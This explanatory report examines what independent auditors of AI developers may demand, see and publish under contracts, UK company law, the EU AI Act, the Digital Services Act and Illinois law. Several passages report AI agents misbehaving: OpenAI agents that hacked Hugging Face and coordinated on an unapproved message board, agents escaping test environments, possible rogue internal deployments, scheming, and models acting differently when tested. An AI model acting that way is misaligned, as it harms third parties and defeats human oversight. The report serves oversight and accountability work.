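# What independent auditors of AI developers may ask for, see and publish

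## Who audits AI developers, and how the practice began

Independent auditors of artificial intelligence (AI) are people and organisations outside an AI developer who check its models, its safety practices, or its claims about either. Developers are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which train and release the most advanced models. Auditors who mainly test models are usually called evaluators. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that has pushed for legislation on outside checking, put their number at a few dozen organisations worldwide.

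Anyone with an account can try a released model, and most evaluators start with no more access than that. To see more, they need the developer's consent, which usually comes in a private contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how outside checks should work, notes that the public rarely learns the terms.

### What developers test themselves

The developer's own staff do most of the testing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes the usual process on behalf of the industry. Staff first test what the model can do by giving it questions and tasks in areas where skill is dangerous, such as biological weapons or hacking, and compare the results with a threshold the company set in advance. If the model crosses the threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, then tests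 whether they work and assesses whether it can accept the remaining risk. Other tests check for bad conduct, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned. At release, the developer usually publishes some of the results in a document called a system card.

Testing should continue after release because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they report that companies frequently update their systems without letting outside assessors examine them again.

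### Four kinds of outside check

Outsiders do four rather different jobs, and people tend to call all of them audits.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, ran one on OpenAI's Astra model before its public release in 2026. NPR reported, based on SecureBio's disclosure, that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days for the evaluation. SecureBio narrowed the evaluation's scope but then got only four days. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

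In a review of a risk report, the reviewer judges whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion that its models pose little danger. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems, reviewed that section and thought the argument weak. Part of it rested on a survey about the model's use inside the company. METR's reviewers objected to the small sample and the coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". They wrote that they would likely have disagreed with the report on this evidence alone, but they accepted its conclusion because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. A capability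 evaluation could have supported Anthropic's conclusion without showing that the report's argument for it was weak.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and coordinated the attack on a message board that nobody had approved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what three researchers could establish in a six-day incident investigation on OpenAI's premises. Two of them came from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit that works on loss of control. There was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at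 all* (2026). METR estimates that a full investigation, one that looked for the cause in particular training runs, could take weeks or months, The Decoder reported.

An audit of claims against a standard is the kind closest to an accountant's work. The auditor checks whether a company's conduct matches a stated claim or rule. Such audits hardly exist yet. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025 and concluded that auditing in their full sense had not begun. The nearest finished example is *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the published safety policies of twelve developers. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already follow would score 54%, three times the median. But the paper scored promises rather than conduct, and many of the promises were so vague that an outsider would struggle to tell whether a company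 had kept them.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, has begun work that is closer to a real audit of developers' claims. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors should try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. Under a November 2026 agreement, described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, its staff will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. The work will take four months, so any verdict will come in 2027.

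### Who does the checking, and for whom

The phrase "independent auditor" covers anyone outside the developer, but outsiders differ a good deal in how free they are.

Internal checkers are the developer's own staff. They know the systems best and see the most, but they work to the company's deadlines, and Brundage and colleagues point to pressure on safety teams to narrow a test or sign off early. Commissioned checkers are outsiders whom the developer chooses and whose terms it largely sets. OpenAI explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its outside assessors payment, which some decline, and that it reviews and approves what they publish.

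A fully independent evaluator chooses its own questions and publishes its findings without asking the company. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades developers this way. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticizes the companies' safety frameworks for sometimes lacking "genuinely independent audits". Such evaluators usually get little access, since a company has little reason to open its systems to a critic it did not invite. Much of the best-known work is only partly independent. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model time from them and cannot study an unreleased model unless the developer provides it.

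METR began as ARC Evals, a project of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and says it became a separate organisation in December 2023. It has since worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research focuses on scheming, in which an AI model covertly subverts its developer to pursue unintended goals. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. SecureBio covers biology, and its Virology Capabilities Test is among the outside benchmarks OpenAI cites for GPT-5.

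Commercial firms have become involved more recently. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, is working with Anthropic on model evaluations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to break a model's safeguards, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

The British and US governments also run testing bodies. Britain's is the AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. The US body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which replaced the US AI Safety Institute and is part of the Commerce Department. Brundage and colleagues report that the two bodies' pre-release tests have found safety problems that developers then fixed. In the same paper, they doubt that governments can do all the work, because governments struggle to hire and keep people with the right skills.

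### From GPT-4 to teams inside the company

OpenAI traces its use of outside evaluators to GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Since then it has let outside groups test early checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. In September 2023, ARC Evals argued for "responsible scaling policies", in which a developer plans stronger safeguards as its models' measured abilities grow. Many developers later adopted similar policies, which gave outsiders written commitments to hold them to.

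Government testing followed. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published their first joint pre-release evaluation, of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the model completed 90% of the cybersecurity tasks at non-expert level and 36% of those at apprentice level. It fell below human experts on biological research questions, though it beat them in some cases when the testers gave it specialist software. The testers also got it to produce answers that its safeguards should have blocked. The testing was voluntary, as Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let the American institute test their models before and after release.

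Such tests usually came late, on the final checkpoint shortly before public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that falls short. A developer may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the worst risks arise during that internal use. Much of the danger depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. And a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

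Reviews of a developer's reasoning partly addressed the second of these points. For gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to download, the company ran experiments to estimate how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it for harm. Few organisations outside the large companies had the equipment to repeat those experiments, so OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its method and changed it in response. METR then began to review Anthropic's risk reports.

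In February and March 2026 METR assessed companies, whereas earlier work had mostly assessed one model at a time. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning, along with private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not have made it hard to shut down. Testing public products could not have answered this question, because it concerned the companies' internal models and practices. Companies could leave the pilot without any public notice, and METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot for "robust accountability".

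The Hugging Face attack came a few months later. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had given six METR staff access to its internal systems, and OpenAI had signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

### Why outsiders need private information

Each of these steps took auditors further into the company. Brundage and colleagues explain why outsiders can learn only so much without such access, using comparisons with other industries. Investors rely on a company's accounts because an auditor has read records they cannot see and published a conclusion. Manufacturers pay independent laboratories to test consumer goods because shoppers avoid products that nobody trustworthy has checked. They judge that leading AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than company accounts, consumer products or food supply chains. Companies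 write their own system cards, as they do their financial statements, and somebody else ought to check them.

The paper calls for developers to publish more, but full publication would expose trade secrets and help people defeat the safeguards, and most readers could not interpret the details anyway. Someone the public trusts therefore has to examine any evidence that must stay private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives much the same reason for letting evaluators in, saying that some information relevant to the company's safety work could be useful to malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

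Buying the product and testing it doesn't fill the gap either, though it largely would for a kettle. A developer may keep its most dangerous systems for internal use. It may also serve a weaker version of a model without telling anyone when its computers are overloaded, so a tester on the public service cannot be sure which version the results describe. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, from earlier in 2026, shows what private material adds. It lists what its reviewers drew on: five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

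The comparison with accounting has limits, some of which Brundage and colleagues concede. Accountants work to settled standards, which AI auditors mostly lack. Financial audits also have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud, so private access would not by itself protect the public from a developer set on deceiving its auditors. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that do this kind of checking, including METR, Apollo and Transluce. Still, Anthropic, which would face the audits, has accepted the central step of the argument.

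The harder disagreement is over who runs the audit. The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to engage outsiders where appropriate, at times and depths that suit the model and the risk. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria and to change the scope when they find something. A company can therefore welcome outside checking in principle and still control most of what makes it useful. This leaves open what the auditor may see, whether the auditor asks openly or tests the product as an unannounced customer, who sets the terms of the work, and what the auditor may say in public.

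## What a right to information consists of

An auditor has a right to information when somebody else has an enforceable duty to supply it. To describe such a right exactly, one has to answer five questions:

- Who holds it?
- Who must answer?
- Which records and questions does it cover?
- When can the holder use it?
- What follows a refusal?

A flaw in one part of a right to information can undermine the rest. A right to a developer's incident logs is of little use if the developer chooses when to hand them over and has deleted them by then. If only the company must answer, the auditor cannot require answers from the engineer who wrote the code and has since left.

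The consequence of a refusal matters most, because without one the developer is free to refuse. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to see the data that companies hold about them, but *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems built from several components, reports that weak enforcement makes this access hard to obtain. Nearly 75% of the audits it covers took an internal approach, and the review suggests that this is because insiders already have access.

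### Rights, permissions and protections

"Access" for AI auditors can mean a right, a permission or a protection. Suppose an evaluator wants the July records of a developer's internal monitoring system. If the evaluator has a right, the developer must produce them. If it has a permission, the developer lets it read the records but can stop at any time. If it has only a protection, such as a safe harbour, it can't be sued or lose its account for probing the product in good faith, but the developer doesn't have to produce the records.

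Most evaluators of advanced AI rely on the developer's permission. The Frontier Model Forum's phrase "where appropriate" gives them no firmer basis for access, since the companies judge what is appropriate. Permission can still be generous. In its 2026 pilot, METR read raw model reasoning, which no evaluator could have obtained by relying on a safe harbour. But permission becomes unreliable when the developer runs short of time or the auditor starts to find things the developer would rather keep quiet.

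### The company auditor's right

British law gives the people who audit company accounts a right with all five parts. Part 16 of the Companies Act 2006 requires a company to have its annual accounts audited unless it is exempt. The exemptions are mainly for small companies, dormant companies and some subsidiaries.

Under section 499 of the Companies Act 2006, the auditor may inspect the company's accounting records at any time, whether the company keeps them on paper or electronically. The auditor may also demand whatever information or explanations "he thinks necessary for the performance of his duties as auditor", so the auditor, not the company, judges what is necessary.

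The people who must answer include every officer and employee, anyone who holds the company's books, its British subsidiaries, and those subsidiaries' own staff and auditors. They also include anyone who held one of these positions at the time the question concerns, so a finance director must still answer after resigning. For foreign subsidiaries, section 500, *Auditor's right to information from overseas subsidiaries*, lets the auditor require the parent company to obtain from them what the auditor "may reasonably require". That is a more objective test than what the auditor thinks necessary.

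Nobody has to disclose material protected by legal professional privilege, such as confidential legal advice. Prosecutors cannot use a person's answers to the auditor as evidence against them, except in a prosecution for misleading the auditor.

Section 501, *Auditor's rights to information*, sets the penalties for refusing or lying. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives an auditor information that is misleading, false or deceptive on a material point faces up to two years in prison. Failing to answer without delay is also an offence, unless a prompt answer was not reasonably practicable, but it carries only a modest fine. The section also leaves auditors free to seek an injunction, a court order compelling the company to comply.

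These penalties have had limited effect. Redcentric, a British IT company, published audited results in June 2016 that overstated its cash by more than £12.2 million. The auditors had a right to the true records, but according to the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, the former finance director Estelle Croft gave them falsified bank statements instead. She pleaded guilty in 2021 to seven counts of misleading an auditor, alongside other offences, and received three years in prison for all the offences.

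Prosecutions like this are rare. *Tougher action must be taken against those who mislead auditors*, an opinion article that the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW published without endorsing, says sections 499 to 501 are almost never enforced. It blames the low maximum sentence and the rule that keeps people's answers out of other criminal cases. That rule may well encourage people to talk to auditors, so the harm it does is harder to judge than the article suggests.

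### What a refusal does to the audit opinion

The auditor can put pressure on the company without waiting for a prosecutor. The auditor signs an opinion on whether the accounts are free of serious misstatement, and a company that withholds evidence risks not getting a clean one.

The procedure is in the Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 705 (Revised June 2016)* (2016), from the body that sets British auditing standards. When managers restrict an audit in a way that is likely to affect the opinion, the auditor first asks them to lift the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor tells the people who oversee the company, usually its board, and looks for another way to get the evidence. If none works, the next step depends on how much could be hidden:

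- If the undetected errors could be material but confined to part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts "except for the possible effects" of the gap.
- If they could be material and spread through the accounts, the auditor withdraws where the law and circumstances allow. Otherwise the auditor disclaims an opinion, which means stating that the evidence was too thin to support one.

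An auditor who qualifies or disclaims an opinion because evidence is missing must explain why it is missing. An auditor who disclaims may not approve one part of the accounts in the same report. The auditor must also replace the statement that the accounts "have been audited" with one saying only that the company engaged the auditor to audit them. *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), from Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, keeps the basic rule that missing evidence leads to a modified opinion.

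A financial auditor has leverage because the company needs the signed opinion. The law requires most larger companies to have an audit, and investors and lenders read the result. A manager who hides a ledger can expect the auditor to tell those readers that something was missing.

The auditor also may not agree to stay silent about missing information as a favour to the client's managers. The official explanatory notes to the *Companies Act 2006* list the auditor's duties, which include reporting any failure to get all the information needed. Better Regulation, a legal reference service, reproduces the section that makes it an offence for an auditor to leave that statement out knowingly or recklessly.

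AI evaluators could copy part of this without a new law. They could list in each report what they asked for and did not get, and decline to give a conclusion when too much is missing. But they would have much less leverage, because developers have released models for years without anything like a signed audit opinion, and the companies in METR's pilot could quit without announcing it. The practice also fails if the developer can remove the list of refusals from the report.

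### Three arrangements that fall short

Evaluators and regulators have proposed or used several arrangements that resemble the company auditor's right. The table sets three of them against it.

| | Company auditor (UK) | Evaluator who may ask for more | Contract that names no remedy | Auditor hired by a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the right | The auditor | Nobody | The evaluator | The regulator |
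| Who must answer | The company, its staff and former staff, its UK subsidiaries | Nobody | The developer that signed | Whoever the law names |
| What it covers | Accounting records, and explanations the auditor thinks necessary | What the developer agrees to | What the contract lists | What the regulator's powers cover |
| When | At all times | When the developer agrees | During the contract | When the regulator chooses to act |
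| What follows a refusal | Fine, possible injunction, modified opinion | Nothing | A lawsuit at most | The regulator's penalties, if it uses them |

Asking for more can help, since developers sometimes agree, as Anthropic did when METR's reviewers sent it questions. But an evaluator who can only ask has none of the five parts of a right to information. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is an example. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that it covered seven questions fixed in advance, that the investigators could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. These limits did become public, but such a broad power to redact could also cover a refusal of an evaluator's request, because a refusal is non-public until somebody reports it.

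A contract can supply four of the five parts by naming the documents, the staff to interview and the dates, although it binds only those who sign it and so does not cover former employees. If it does not say what happens when the developer withholds something, the evaluator can still sue for breach, but the lawsuit would probably outlast the audit. The evaluator would also struggle to show a financial loss, because the people whom a missed danger might hurt are not parties to the contract.

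SecureBio disclosed that it got less time with Astra than OpenAI had agreed to. Such disclosure may be the most useful remedy an evaluator has. A contract could easily give the evaluator the right to publish any refusal, or extend the deadline for every day of delay. Few outsiders can check whether contracts do this, because the terms are rarely public. Brundage and colleagues add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

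When a regulator hires the auditor, all five parts of the right may exist, but the regulator holds them. If the developer stonewalls, the auditor must go back to the regulator and hope that it acts. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared auditing in nine settings, including nuclear cybersecurity, aviation and company accounts. In their scheme, public bodies get access through security clearances and legal mandates, while outside auditors depend on clearance, whoever appoints them. They expect auditors chosen by the audited company to be lenient so that they are chosen again. A regulator's appointee has less reason to be lenient. The scheme's categories are idealised, and the study did not measure how well each regime works.

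The regulator could close the gap by delegating its powers to the auditor in writing. It could also do the work itself, as Stein and colleagues recommend for the most safety-critical tests, those that look inside a model. They estimate that this could take hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU. Hiring that many would be hard, given the recruitment problems that Brundage and colleagues describe.

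### A right to rummage?

A developer can object that the company auditor is a poor model for the AI auditor. A company auditor may ask for what "he thinks necessary", but accounting standards settle what the accounts must show and what counts as a misstatement. AI auditing has no such agreed standards, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge. Without them, almost any document might count as necessary, and the auditor would have a right to search through trade secrets and private data.

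The objection is right that the scope needs a boundary, but the claim being audited can set that boundary without an industry-wide standard. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao 2026) calls a claim auditable when four things are fixed before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the matter and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these.

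Zhao gives the example of an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. Zhao turns this into a claim that can be checked: every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March complied with version 3 of a named policy, which requires a person to approve the recipient and attachment beforehand. An auditor could check it against the agent's own log, the log of the server that issues approvals, and the mail system's delivery log. The auditor could demand those three logs for the relevant period and would need no other records.

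The verdict can be "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". In the example, one email had a confirmation in the agent's chat window but no approval on the server, and that single exception contradicts the claim. The server's log for another email was lost in a storage migration, so the auditor marks that email "undecidable" and names the missing record. This verdict resembles a disclaimed opinion and has the same weakness outside accounting. A firm that expects to fail will prefer "undecidable" to "contradicted", and may deliberately lose its logs, unless its customers or regulators insist on "supported".

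Tying scope to the claim also fits the results of simulated audits by Goyal and colleagues. When they tested whether small models treated two groups differently, extra queries and computing power helped more than access to the models' internals. When they tried to catch a developer passing off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another, access to the internals was decisive. A fixed entitlement would therefore give auditors more access than they need for the first task or too little for the second.

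The developer usually writes the claim, which can limit the audit. Zhao's version is already narrower than what the firm said, because it leaves out emails without attachments. A developer that wanted less scrutiny could publish fewer or vaguer claims, and many published safety frameworks are already vague. Brundage and colleagues avoid this by having auditors also judge a company against regulations and the industry's best practices, with access in proportion to the audit's scope and the level of confidence sought. That brings back some of the dispute over standards, but a named rule or practice still limits what the auditor can reasonably ask to see.

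The scope of an incident investigation is harder to set, since investigators often start without a claim to test. Agreeing on seven questions in advance may stop an investigator from searching too widely, but it can also stop them from following unexpected evidence. Section 499 offers a workable compromise, in which the law fixes the purpose of the audit and the auditor decides what that purpose requires. For an incident, the purpose could be to establish what happened, why, and whether it could happen again, and the investigator would then choose which records to see.

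## What the law obliges developers to disclose

Lawmakers have started to require AI developers to disclose information, but they have mostly given regulators the power to demand it. Such a law helps an outside auditor only if a regulator appoints the auditor, or if the law requires the developer to hire one and open its records. The European Union lets its regulator appoint experts to examine AI models. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire auditors.

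### Documents and models under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and serve as the basis for other products. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning dangers that could spread across the EU, and must report serious incidents. According to the European Commission, these duties began in August 2025, and its power to enforce them through its AI Office began on 2 August 2026.

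In the Commission's published text of the act, Article 91 covers requests for documents, Article 92 covers evaluations of a model, Article 93 covers the measures that may follow, and Article 101 covers fines.

Under Article 91, the Commission may demand the documentation that providers must already keep, including the results of their own testing, and any other information it needs to judge whether a provider complies. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, list what the Commission wants, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission makes a request. A scientific panel that advises the Commission can also prompt a request if it gives good reasons.

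Only the provider has to answer the Commission. A lawyer may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for mistakes. The article does not let the Commission question individual engineers, whereas a British company's auditor can question both current and former ones.

Article 92 lets the Commission examine the model itself, after the AI Office has consulted a board of national representatives. It can do this when a provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office's powers as designed to escalate, and the office will probably use them that way. But the text does not oblige it to ask for documents first when it is investigating a systemic risk.

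The Commission may do the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can request access to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send inputs to the model and receive its outputs, or through other technical means, including source code.

In July 2026, the Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which clarified how much access it may have to a provider's model. It may ask for the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Its access can be as broad as that of the provider's employees, as long as that suits the purpose of the evaluation. The provider may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

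The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, but only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Otherwise, the developer could watch the evaluation and learn what the evaluators are looking for. However, switching off logging raises a security concern, because companies use logs to find out who copied their weights.

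In principle, an expert appointed by the Commission could see about as much as an embedded evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI, and the developer could not refuse access. But the right to access belongs to the Commission, which decides whether to evaluate, whom to appoint and what to request. The expert must also keep sensitive information confidential.

A provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with either kind of request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

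This penalty has two weaknesses. The same ceiling applies to refusing a request and to breaking the act's other rules for these models, so a developer hiding a serious breach may be fined no more for refusing than for disclosing it. Although Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments in passing, the power it grants is to impose fines, with no clear power to charge for each day of delay.

Article 93 may worry developers more. The Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that does not comply. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it sees an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage. For a company racing its rivals, a delayed European launch could easily cost more than the fine.

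### The Commission's first requests

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. But it used its formal powers within a month of getting them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first letters to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

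Some of the letters concerned safety and security, including independent outside evaluations and how providers monitor models after release. Others went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined the informal talks. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its spokesman said there were more than thirty, as reported in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

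Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, reports that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". In several areas of EU law, a company may ignore a simple request but must answer one that the Commission makes by formal decision. Mondaq describes the same distinction for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, though a misleading answer to a simple request can lead to a fine. Article 91, which governs models, contains no such distinction, and Article 101 lists failure to comply with an Article 91 request as a ground for a fine. On the plain text the letters were therefore binding, but a developer could argue that their title suggests otherwise.

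Nobody has had to settle this yet, because the companies replied. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters in November that the AI Office was analysing their answers. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the act requires, but the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. No legal power can fix that directly, because a demand for records produces only what the developer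 noticed and kept.

It is also unclear whether the act covers these incidents, because the agents escaped during tests. The act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts consider the act inapplicable because of this exemption, while a Commission official thinks it can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. If the experts are right, the Commission's powers may not cover models that developers use only internally.

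The Commission's capacity is another limit. Some months before the new powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Those people have to oversee every provider of advanced models that operates in the EU. The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until these are ready, it may have a right to model weights that it would struggle to use safely.

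### When the EU expects outside evaluators

The AI Act does not spell out how a provider should test for systemic risk. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that most of the relevant providers have signed. A provider that has not signed must show that it complies in some other way.

Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to the tests they run themselves. The Code allows two exceptions:

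- The developer can leave out the outsiders if it can show that a model is about as safe as, or safer than, a suitable earlier model.
- It can also proceed without them if it searched early and failed to find anyone qualified. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for twenty working days. The developer then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

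The developer makes both judgements, at least initially. The exception for similar models is the more worrying, because a company would rely largely on its own tests to show that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one, and an outsider would otherwise have checked those tests. The Commission could still challenge the judgement afterwards, and some exception seems sensible when a developer releases a minor update every few weeks.

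The Code also requires "appropriate" access for the evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the Code does not specify what this means. It may mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. They think these correspond to quite different levels of access, from sending a model questions and reading its answers to fully inspecting its internals. On that reading, two signatories could give very different access and both claim to comply.

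The AI Office has been trying to fill these gaps. In July 2026 it discussed with evaluation experts a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence, which it describes in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. On 27 November it published a *Call for participants* for a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluators. The call invited views on whether these evaluators should see internal-only models and incident records, how to settle disputes over scope, and on what grounds a provider might redact or delay a report. As of December 2026, the EU has not settled the terms that matter most to the evaluators now starting work inside the companies.

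An evaluator working under the Code has no claim of its own against the developer, which owes its duty to the Commission. If the developer allows four days instead of five, the evaluator can complain to the AI Office through its complaint tool but cannot insist on the fifth day.

### Yearly audits of online platforms

EU law already gives auditors stronger rights over large online services than over AI developers. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors check whether the company has met its duties under the act, which include assessing the risks its service creates for society.

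The platform must give its auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their oral or written questions. It may not obstruct the audit or put undue pressure on the auditors. The auditors' opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative, and their report must explain why they could not examine anything they left out. For either of the last two opinions, they also make recommendations, and the platform has a month to explain how it will follow them or justify not doing so. The published report may omit confidential information, but the Commission and the national regulator get the full version.

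EU law requires platforms to be audited every year. The AI Act has no equivalent requirement for AI developers, and their regulator may inspect them when it chooses. The platform audit is obviously flawed because the company picks and pays its auditor. But the regulator sees what the public version of the audit report leaves out, so an auditor who is lenient with a client takes some risk.

### Illinois and the other American states

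Illinois is the first American state to require something similar of AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law in 2026, requires each large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, these include risks from the developer's internal use of its models. The law firm Cooley (2026) likened the Act's audits to those under the EU's Digital Services Act.

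The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Every year the developer must hire an independent auditor and provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. According to Wilson Sonsini, these include unredacted versions of materials that the developer publishes.

| | EU AI Act, Article 92 | Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Illinois SB 315 |
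|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The Commission | The platform | The developer |
| What the company must open | The model, up to the access its own employees have | All relevant data and premises, plus answers to questions | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit |
| How often | When the Commission decides | Every year | Every year from 2028 |
| Who can demand the full findings | The Commission | The Commission and the national regulator | No state body has an explicit right |
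| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 6% of worldwide turnover | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The Illinois auditor is in a better position than any evaluator who relies on a contract, because the developer cannot lawfully stop cooperating. But an auditor who asks for a log and does not get it may have no remedy under the act. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier, only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and it gives private parties no right to sue. The auditor can tell the attorney general, who may or may not act. The maximum penalty of $3 million is also small for a large developer. One with $10 billion in yearly revenue would take in that much in less than three hours.

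The public gets a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the audit results, but DLA Piper (2026) found no provision that explicitly entitles any state body to see the unredacted version. The developer must keep that version while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so it will still exist if an investigator later seeks it by other legal means.

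The scope of the audit could be disputed. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of the developer's compliance with the act's obligations, plus an assessment of its internal controls. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes an audit of compliance with the act's framework requirements. On Morrison Foerster's narrower reading, an auditor might not check whether the company reported its incidents properly. On either reading, a company that commits to little in its framework would have an easier audit.

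California and New York have laws comparable to Illinois's, but neither requires an audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* confirmed in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* treats the audit as the main difference between Illinois's law and the other two. California's SB 53 is already in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish their safety frameworks. The California and New York laws give outside evaluators no more information than they give the public.

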